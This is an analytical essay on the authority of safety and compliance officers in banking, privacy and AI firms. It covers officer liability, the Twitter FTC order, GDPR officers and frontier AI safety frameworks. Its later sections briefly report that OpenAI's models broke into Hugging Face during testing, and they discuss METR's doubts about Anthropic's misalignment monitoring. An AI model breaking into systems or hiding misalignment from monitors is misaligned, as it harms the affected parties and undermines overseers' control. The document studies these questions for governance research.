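These decisions are the best argument for holding officers liable. An officer who can escape blame by warning the right person has a strong reason to warn them, and the warning then becomes evidence against whoever ignores it. But this works only if the executive can be held liable too, because otherwise the executive can ignore the warning and go ahead without personal risk.

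Making the safety officer liable can also make his warnings less useful. He gains little when a product succeeds, so if he fears prosecution, he does best to object to nearly everything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior relies on a better-informed subordinate partly because they want similar things. An executive who believes her safety officer is mainly protecting himself has less reason to trust his judgment, even when the danger is real.

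Martin (2015), in *Compliance Officers*, notes that American securities law can hold supervisors responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' violations. The SEC says that compliance staff are not supervisors just because they give advice, but having the power to hire, reward or punish people, or to stop illegal conduct, suggests that they are. An officer who gains a veto may therefore become liable for what other people do, and a cautious one might prefer to remain an adviser. Martin would hold officers responsible for their own illegal acts, and for other people's only if the officers really control those people.

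### Rare charges and widespread fear

Compliance officers worry about liability much more than the number of cases would suggest. The New York City Bar Association cites surveys by the law firm DLA Piper in which 74% of chief compliance officers were at least somewhat concerned about it, and in 2016 two-thirds said it would make them think more carefully about future jobs. But the association acknowledges a "relative paucity" of recent cases against officers who had arguably acted in good faith, and Martin found little evidence that federal regulators wanted to punish officers for other people's violations.

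A precise comparison isn't possible, because the association describes individual cases and doesn't count how many officers regulators charged or could have charged. The fear may be rational, since a small chance of losing a career can outweigh a large chance of losing a month's pay, and the standard is unclear where honest officers most need it. In 2015 the SEC's head of enforcement said that the agency charged officers who joined in misconduct, obstructed an investigation or showed a "wholesale failure" to do their jobs. The first two are fairly clear, but a regulator judges the third after the damage, when the missing safeguard looks obvious.

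In ThinkAdvisor's *Why SEC Actions Against CCOs Could Boost Bad Behavior* (2021), the same bar association goes further, arguing that charging officers may increase violations because anxious officers pull back from their firms or leave. The surveys are better evidence that officers are anxious than that they pull back or leave, since saying you would think carefully about a job is different from turning it down. Still, officers have the most to fear at companies with few compliance staff and managers who overrule them, and these are the companies that most need a good officer.

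On this evidence, it is better to hold the executive personally liable. Bankers under the Australian and British regimes reported some defensive behaviour, but also more consultation and clearer decisions. The case for charging safety officers depends on regulators consistently sparing those who tried to do their jobs. An officer who lies or hides test results should still be liable, and the Australian approach would cover that by making officers responsible for running their own function properly.

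### Personal liability in AI law

The main laws on frontier AI do not follow the Australian model. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, both in force, impose duties and fines on the company. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 appear to do the same. None seems to require a developer to name an executive who will personally answer to a regulator if a dangerous model gets out.

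A law that imposes duties on companies can still expose individuals to liability. Financial institutions have the duty to run a programme against money laundering, but the law's penalty clause also mentions their officers and employees, and in 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against Haider. The penalty clause in California's SB 53 mentions only the developer, so a safety head is unlikely to face a similar case under that law. Prosecutors could still use ordinary fraud law against an executive who lied to investors about safety tests.

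Lawmakers have proposed personal liability and then dropped it. Under early versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, people who submitted false safety certifications could have been prosecuted for perjury. The bill's sponsor replaced that provision with civil penalties after companies objected, much as the Australian government had dropped fines for bankers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but set no personal penalties for those staff.

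Proposals in Congress have also focused on companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme. It does not single out the executive who approves the deployment.

An AI version of the Australian regime would need to name that executive, and to hold the safety head responsible only for the quality of the tests and for reporting them honestly. It should not name too many people, because ASIC and APRA warn that registering large numbers of less senior staff can dilute accountability. The ban would be harder to copy. APRA can keep somebody out of banking because every bank needs a licence and every accountable person has to register, but an AI executive barred from one developer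 could found another unless the law created a similar register.

Banking regulation may produce the closest thing to such a regime. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, what the SMCR expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. That guidance would apply to banks that use AI models, so a bank executive could be personally answerable for harm from an AI system even if nobody at the company that built it was.

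## When can staff at a technology company refuse an executive?

A bank can eventually see the result of ignoring its risk officer in its accounts, but a technology company may never see the result of ignoring its privacy officer. Suppose users give a social network their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the advertising team wants to use them to target ads. Most users would not notice, few could put a price on the harm, and the company would earn more. A privacy officer's objection would rest mostly on her judgement that users would feel deceived and that a regulator might agree. An AI safety team is in much the same position when it advises against releasing a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so privacy officers are its closest precedent.

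### Vague laws and active regulators

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers named as leaders by their peers. It was the first sustained study of how companies manage privacy since 1994. They later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, a talk published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, mentions scores of interviews with privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators.

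Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States. Companies there treated privacy as a business risk and built it into their products. French and Spanish companies focused more on completing the procedures the law required.

Germany and the United States both had vague standards and regulators who took an interest in how companies met them. The main American regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress never listed what those are. The two countries are still a surprising pair, because Germany had a general data protection law and required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, while the United States had no general privacy law and left most companies free to do without one.

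A vague legal standard makes the officer's judgement valuable because colleagues cannot look up the answer themselves. A manager can follow a checklist to comply with a law that requires the company to register each database. But to comply with a law against treating users unfairly, he needs someone who knows which cases the regulator has brought, what worries the regulator's staff and what users expect.

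In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate really decides when she knows enough to choose and her superior doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the officer knows enough 90% of the time. If precise rules mean that the executive knows enough 80% of the time, she really decides 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). If vague rules mean that he knows enough only 20% of the time, she decides 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The executive also has to care about the answer, and an active regulator gives him a reason to. Without an active regulator, he could interpret a vague law to suit himself.

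Five countries are too few to establish that vagueness was the cause. German officers also had legal protection against dismissal, and elected works councils could support them in disputes over monitoring employees. Either might explain the officers' influence, even if vague standards had no effect. In the United States, Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading officers, who probably had more influence than most. *Privacy in Europe*, their article on the European interviews, appeared while the European Union was still debating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gave all member countries largely the same rules in 2018.

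### What happens below the privacy chief

Waldman (2017), in *Designing Without Privacy*, accepted that some chief privacy officers were powerful but argued that they could not build privacy into a company's routine by themselves. Engineers make many of the important decisions, such as what data an app collects by default and how long a database keeps it. Waldman therefore studied the technologists who design products and the lawyers who draft privacy notices.

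He found that privacy played little part in much of the design work. Technologists tended to understand it narrowly, for example as giving users notice or keeping data secure. An engineer with that understanding could encrypt the phone numbers in the opening example, mention advertising in the privacy policy and think the job was done. Nobody would have thought to consult the privacy officer, who might have objected.

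In later work, Waldman argued that privacy offices often turn legal duties into paperwork, such as impact assessments, training records and audit trails, that satisfies regulators without changing products. This is the symbolic compliance that Edelman described in employment law. Waldman argued that many of the people producing the paperwork sincerely care about privacy, but their employers reward them for documents that reduce legal risk.

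The two bodies of research conflict less than they appear to. A chief privacy officer may win most of the arguments that reach her while engineers settle hundreds of smaller questions without her. Both sets of studies rely on interviews, and people at each level see only part of the company. To measure privacy officers' influence, researchers would need design records from before and after privacy reviews, which companies rarely release. Waldman's findings are a reason to look at who chooses the training data and writes the tests when assessing an AI safety team's authority, since those choices are made long before anyone considers whether to release the model.

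### Twitter under a federal order

Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter targeted advertising by matching users' phone numbers and email addresses against advertisers' lists. Many users had supplied these details to protect their accounts. The practice affected more than 140 million users, according to Check My Ads (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to the FTC with several others. Twitter was already under a 2011 FTC order over lax security. In May 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a stricter order lasting 20 years.

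The text of the 2022 order is attached to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which Twitter's successor company asks the FTC to end it. Several of its terms bear on whether an employee can say no:

- Before changing any practice that gives access to users' personal information, the company must assess the risks. If they are material, it must write a review that names the outsiders who will get access, explains why it rejected other safeguards, and records the decision.
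- A senior officer, or a senior team of no more than five people, must be responsible for any decision to give access to that information.
- The company must control access to its databases and to the systems that can open users' accounts.
- A senior manager must certify every year that the company is complying, and an outside assessor approved by the FTC must check the programme every two years.

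Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and became its only director, so the regular board reports required by the Federal Trade Commission's order would now go to him alone. The company had no general counsel from that day. Its chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and its chief privacy officer resigned the day after. Within two weeks, the people with the most formal authority to object had left.

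Musk then invited several writers to examine internal records of how Twitter had moderated posts. They began publishing their findings, the "Twitter Files", on 2 December. *FTC Says Twitter Staff Prevented Musk Violating Privacy Order* (Berg, 2024) reports that Musk told employees to give the writers "full access to everything", with "no limits at all". Such access could have exposed users' private messages and contact details to people outside the company.

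Long-serving security employees at Twitter did not follow Elon Musk's instructions. They kept the writers out of the company's systems, and other employees operated the systems for them instead, according to the Sun Journal's report on a letter from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. In the letter, sent to House Republicans on 21 February 2024, Khan wrote that the staff had been right to worry because Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the FTC's privacy order. The FTC's investigation was still open at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024).

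Court filings support the broader picture of an owner giving detailed instructions while compliance staff left. In September 2023 the Department of Justice filed its *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). Axios (2023) quoted its claim that Musk "exercised granular control" and sometimes gave directions that may have endangered privacy and security. The filing drew on testimony from five former employees, who Newsday reported had described a "chaotic environment". According to Fortune (2023), they included the former chief privacy officer and the former director of security engineering. These witnesses knew the systems well, but they had left the company and may have wanted to defend their own work.

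### Why the refusal worked

The order probably helped staff refuse, though nobody can say how much. It required access controls and a written review, so a security engineer could tell the new owner that her refusal kept the company out of legal trouble, rather than appealing only to good practice. The threat of penalties was believable because Twitter had just paid $150 million for violating the previous order. But competent security staff might well have refused to give outsiders unlimited access anyway, and European privacy law gave them another reason. Comparing Twitter with a similar company under no order would help show how much the order mattered, but no such case is on record.

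The staff also had two advantages that an AI safety team may lack. They controlled the systems, so Musk needed somebody's help to get what he wanted. A safety team that only writes a recommendation has no such control, because the product team can launch without it. The staff also had an alternative that gave Musk most of what he wanted, since the writers still saw documents and published their articles with the safeguard in place. An eight-week delay to a model's release is a much bigger concession, and a workaround may not exist.

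The case also complicates Bamberger and Mulligan's finding about vague standards. Such standards help a senior officer whose executive wants advice on what the regulator will tolerate. By December 2022 Twitter had lost its senior privacy officer, and the remaining staff faced an owner who had not asked for advice. Specific duties on access were more useful to them than a general duty to be fair. A law could combine broad standards for novel risks with a few fixed procedures that a junior employee can cite.

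### The company's reply

In July 2023, well before Khan's letter, X Corp. (formerly Twitter) asked a federal court to end or change the order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. Fortune reported that the company called the investigation "tainted by bias" and complained of 16 demand letters since the takeover. The court refused in November. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Judge Thomas Hixson said he lacked the power to release the company from the order because the FTC had issued it.

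The company's strongest evidence of FTC bias is testimony from its outside assessor, David Roque of the accounting firm Ernst & Young. He testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the result before his work had begun, and that it expected him to find deficiencies. The firm resigned in early 2023. If an agency tells an assessor what to conclude, the report is weak evidence of whether the company's safeguards work.

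X Corp. also objects to a demand letter of 13 December 2022, in which the FTC asked it to identify every journalist with access to internal files and explain why they had it. The company says the demand had no proper purpose and was an attempt to intimidate it. Check My Ads replies that the FTC had to ask because the order requires the company to keep track of outsiders who get personal information. The FTC needed to know who could see users' data, but it is less clear why it needed to know the purpose of the journalists' work, unless that affected how much data they could reach.

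In its May 2026 petition, X Corp. says it has never violated the order or come close. Khan's letter contradicts the second claim, though the company can fairly answer that no court has tested her conclusion. X Corp. also reports that a new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. That period began months after the Twitter Files, so the finding does not establish what happened in December 2022.

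Congressional Republicans accused the FTC of harassing Musk and withholding records about it. Jordan (2024), the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, complained on 14 February that the agency had produced only one document in response to his demands. Nine days later he wrote that it had handed over 391 more on 21 February, ten months after a subpoena and only after his staff had raised the possibility of contempt proceedings. Khan sent her account of the Twitter Files the same day. The agency was defending itself when it described the staff's intervention, so its tone and emphasis should be treated with caution. That doesn't make the account false, and Jordan's complaint was about missing documents, not about what Musk had asked for.

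In its petition, X Corp. cites the departures of 2022 as a reason to end supervision. It says that everyone responsible for the old failures has left, that its new privacy programme would survive without the order, and that compliance has cost nearly $17 million. Check My Ads points out that any company could escape an order if replacing its compliance staff were enough. It also notes that X Corp. built the new programme because the order required one.

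The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition in June. Twelve states led by Iowa supported the company, while privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) urged the agency in a July letter to refuse the petition. If the order ended, security staff could still cite general privacy law, but they would lose the specific access rules and the yearly certification. The FTC would also have to build a new case before it could penalise the company.

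### Independence written into the job

The GDPR gives data protection officers, as a profession, backing similar to what Twitter's employees had from an order addressed to one company. It requires public bodies to appoint one, along with organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records. More than 700,000 organisations in Europe had registered one by 2023.

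The employer must involve the data protection officer early in every issue that concerns personal data and give her the resources she needs. It may not tell her how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She must report directly to the highest level of management. Regulators can fine an employer that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

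The officer has no veto, however. A company that wants to use security phone numbers for ads must let her examine the plan, but it can then reject her advice. The regulator can penalize the company for excluding her, but if the company consults and overrules her, it can be penalized only if the plan breaks other privacy rules.

The ban on dismissal also has a gap, because it covers only dismissal for doing the job. A company might remove an officer in a reorganisation and deny any connection with her advice. Some countries close part of this gap. In Leistritz (2022), the EU's highest court accepted that German law could require a serious reason for dismissing an officer, even when the reason has nothing to do with data protection.

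The law is also meant to stop officers from judging their own work. In another German case, X-Fab Dresden, the court said in 2023 that a conflict of interest may exist if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. For example, a head of advertising who was also the officer could not credibly approve the advertising team's use of phone numbers.

### What the officers' regulators found

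The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB's) *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports how these protections work in practice. The board brings together the national privacy regulators, 25 of which took part. Those that used the questionnaire sent it to 42,875 organisations and 19,087 officers, and received answers from 15,108 organisations and 2,382 officers. The response rate was 28% overall but 12% among officers.

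Outright retaliation seemed rare. Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents in each country reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. But in the median country, 14% said their officer received instructions on how to do the job, although the law forbids this. The figure was above 20% in eight countries.

Access to top management was also weaker than the law suggests. On average, 17% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to the highest level of management. The most common answer was once or twice a year. An officer who reports once a year can describe general problems but is unlikely to stop a product that launches next week.

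Officers' resources varied widely. In the median country, fewer than half of officers worked full time. In surveys of private companies, 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in surveys of public bodies. Only 47% of officers with a budget controlled it. One regulator warned that officers may hesitate to criticise the management they depend on for money.

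Most of the answers came from the employers, who have reason to flatter themselves. The officers were less positive:

| Average of national results | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The organisation always involves or consults the officer | 27.9% | 20.8% |

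The gaps are suggestive, but they are not gaps between officers and their own employers. Most regulators surveyed only one of the two groups, so differences between countries may account for some of the gap. The questionnaire also had no questions about how large an organisation was or what it did with data, so a small town council may count as much as a social network. Answers were more favourable in regulators' formal investigations than in mass anonymous surveys, perhaps because respondents were more careful to look compliant when the regulator knew who they were.

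The most useful survey question for measuring real authority was about what happens when an organisation rejects the officer's advice. In the median country, only 35% of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons. Recording them would make an executive explain the decision and let a regulator read the explanation later. The Twitter order similarly required the company to explain in each privacy review why it had not adopted other safeguards.

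Enforcement of these protections has been uneven. The EDPB lists eight Belgian decisions between 2020 and 2023 on matters such as conflicts of interest and failure to involve the data protection officer. The Dutch regulator had mostly treated an officer's weak position as an aggravating factor in cases about other violations. A company that never consults its officer may therefore attract a regulator's attention only after a data breach.

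### A compliance function for the largest platforms

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The function must have enough authority, stature and resources, as well as access to the management body. Its head must be a senior manager with separate responsibility for compliance, and the company cannot remove that person without the management body's prior approval.

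The function must make sure that the company identifies and reports risks its service poses to society, such as harm to children or to elections, and takes reasonable measures against them. Its head can warn the management body directly about those risks. This work is closer to an AI safety team's than most work under privacy law is, because the company has to judge dangers that nobody has precisely defined, as well as follow fixed rules.

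Article 41 also makes the management body accountable for keeping the function independent, and requires it to review the company's approach to these risks at least once a year. An outside auditor, whom the platform pays, must assess compliance with the Act every year and give a verdict, and the platform must publish the report. To test the function's authority as well as its form, the auditor would have to find decisions that its staff opposed and check what the company did next.

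Protection against removal also depends on who sits on the management body. Directors who are independent of the chief executive might refuse to dismiss a compliance head who had blocked a popular product. If the owner is the only director, as Musk was at Twitter in late 2022, he would be approving his own decision to dismiss them. A platform may run its European service through a subsidiary with its own directors, but the parent company usually appoints them and can replace them.

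## What authority do AI safety teams have under voluntary commitments?

When executives shut an AI safety team out of a decision, a team under a voluntary commitment can cite only its company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite, whereas the compliance head of a large online platform can cite the law. The research group METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

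Under most frameworks, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for stopping a release, and eight include conditions for stopping development. A safety team's influence depends largely on what happens between the test result and the decision whether to stop.

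### From test result to release

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the procedure from the April 2025 version. Staff put the test results in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and they can do so without involving the group. A board committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse the decision.

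The advisory group therefore has no veto over a release. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm and shape what the testers look for. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the leaders decide on those too. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

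It has also become less clear who runs the tests. That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, specialists in different subjects find the dangers, and someone above them has to combine their findings. Jain can do that, but her influence then depends on her access to the leaders who make the decisions.

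Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal authority. Under the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. The officer's duties also include approving individual release decisions, reviewing major contracts and making sure that the policy has enough resources.

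On paper, the officer can refuse, but OpenAI's advisory group cannot. However, the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer may also be close to the work under review. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues are unlikely to ignore a co-founder, but he is hardly independent of the research. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belonged to the first line of defence, which runs the business, or the second, which challenges it.

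Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, usually see the Risk Report after the two executives approve it. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy itself. These changes require the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust before giving it.

At Google DeepMind, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Version 2.0 of the company's framework named three internal councils that might be involved in governance. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still be involved, but outsiders can no longer tell whether safety staff present their case to an independent body or to the executives who want the release.

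In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. Reviewers from several disciplines advise a leadership team, which makes the decision. xAI's framework is much vaguer about release decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored xAI's procedure at 10% and Meta's at 75%. They gave xAI 75% for its written protection of whistleblowers, however.

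| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | The board |
| Anthropic | Experts who draft the Risk Report and staff who criticise it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit rule |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An unnamed "governance function" | No explicit rule |
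| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | No explicit rule |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Any company's board can overrule its managers, so the last column shows only which companies have written this down for safety decisions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 and 2026, all three leading developers made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what rivals' models already pose.

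Anthropic made the most visible change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models.

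Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also commits to delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

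Under these clauses, a safety team has to argue that a release would add too much risk to what rivals' models already create. Suppose a team estimates a 2% chance that a new model will cause a disaster, but a rival's model already creates nearly the same danger. An executive can reply that the release adds only 0.1 percentage points. That may be true, but the rival's executive can make the same argument, and then neither company holds back. The team also has to judge competitors' safeguards, which it usually cannot inspect.

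Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report first if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If a safety team lost the argument with the chief executive, somebody else would then hear its evidence before the decision took effect.

Other revisions went both ways:

- **xAI** replaced "would" with "may" in many places in August 2025 and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also removed the numerical thresholds in its draft. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.
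- **Google DeepMind** added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. It also replaced a concrete marker of dangerous AI research ability, doubling the rate of progress seen in 2020–2024, with "substantially accelerating" it.
- **Anthropic** excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards in May 2025. In April 2026 it let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. In July 2026 it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

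Anthropic's last change has a plausible security reason, since the company is growing and some of the material is sensitive. But it also means fewer colleagues can check whether the leaders fairly represented what the experts found. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, though they note that a company can weaken its public text without weakening what it does internally.

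### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary, with five steps in between. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did it for the other three groups, and two more checked the scores.

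The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice from any framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and combining the best practices would have scored 75%. Companies could apparently improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but they may still have to invent better ways to measure the risks.

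The median score was 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a central risk function that coordinates the work. Anthropic scored 75% for executive risk officer because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25% on that criterion. The chip designer NVIDIA scored highest for central risk function, at 50%, because it mentioned risk management teams with the authority to intervene.

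A company that scores 0% for a risk officer may still have people who can resist a release. OpenAI scored 0% on that measure but 90% for its advisory group and 90% for board oversight. A higher score also calls for caution, because forcing American banks to appoint chief risk officers did not measurably reduce their risk. An AI company could raise its grade by creating the post without changing anything else.

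The score for challenging management comes closer to measuring real authority. No company scored above 50%, and seven scored 10% or less. OpenAI was among the companies that scored 50%, even though its leaders can bypass the advisory group.

These grades measure companies' written commitments, which companies may not follow. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company that publishes little may still have strong internal practices. The study discloses that SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third. The study also graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

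### Auditors and invited outsiders

The main case for an internal audit function is that somebody inside the company would have to check whether executives follow the framework. Schuett argues that auditors who answer to the board could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. They would also slow the company down, and would be useful only if they understood the technology well enough to recognise a bad practice.

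Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Model audits test for dangers most directly, but they need scarce experts and go out of date as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and cause less delay, and their findings stay valid longer because decision procedures change less often than models. A governance auditor could, for instance, compare the safety staff's written advice on a company's last five releases with what the executives did, and report every mismatch to the board. Such a report would be much better evidence of a safety team's authority than any published framework.

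None of the twelve frameworks clearly describes an internal audit function for AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under the company's independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors examine the risks or only whether staff follow procedures. G42 and Anthropic scored 25%, and seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0%. Large listed companies normally have internal auditors, so a zero may mean only that the framework doesn't give them a role. Anthropic's current policy provides for internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review, but the outside review covers procedure, not results, so it could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a release without assessing whether the approval was sensible.

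Companies have recently done more to bring in outside assessors than to establish auditors of their own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR and three other research organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. These arrangements matter more because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a month earlier, in a dispute that one of them linked to his contacts with METR. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

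METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment shows how much an invited outsider can learn. The review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on the safeguards and the training.

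METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So an outside reviewer could correct the company's public account but could not establish that the models were safe. A conclusion based on the models' limited capabilities will also stop holding as they improve. The review assessed the danger from the models, not whether Anthropic's executives listen to staff who warn them about it.

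### What companies did with earlier promises

Beginning in July 2023, before most AI companies had frameworks, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on its public conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven scored zero.

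The study by Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, so a zero for security is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a zero for publishing test results. The study also could not show whether the commitments had caused the good conduct, because a company may have promised in 2023 to do what it was already doing.

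Also in July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". That month, about half a dozen people familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team had never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. They may have had grievances, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

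The pledge was also less generous than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which would be only 2% of the company's total if that total grew tenfold. OpenAI had set no yearly minimum and named nobody outside management to check that it kept the pledge. Despite the pledge, the team needed its managers' approval for each request for computing power.

### Decisions that cost the companies something

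Safety findings have nonetheless delayed work and added expensive safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its predecessors had, including filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. The burden of proof had therefore shifted in the safety staff's favour, which is the remedy Aghion and Tirole mention in their footnote for an uninformed superior.

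OpenAI gave up more in August 2026. Constantin reports that it paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required new monitoring of its most capable models during training, which aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and adds about 20% to the computing power needed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, these decisions followed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

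Under the 2023 pledge, the superalignment team had to ask for its computing power and could be refused. The 20% for monitoring is a condition of running the training at all, so a manager who wants the model has to accept it. A safety team probably has more real authority if it can attach a requirement to something executives want than if it has a budget they can postpone.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has since released the model.

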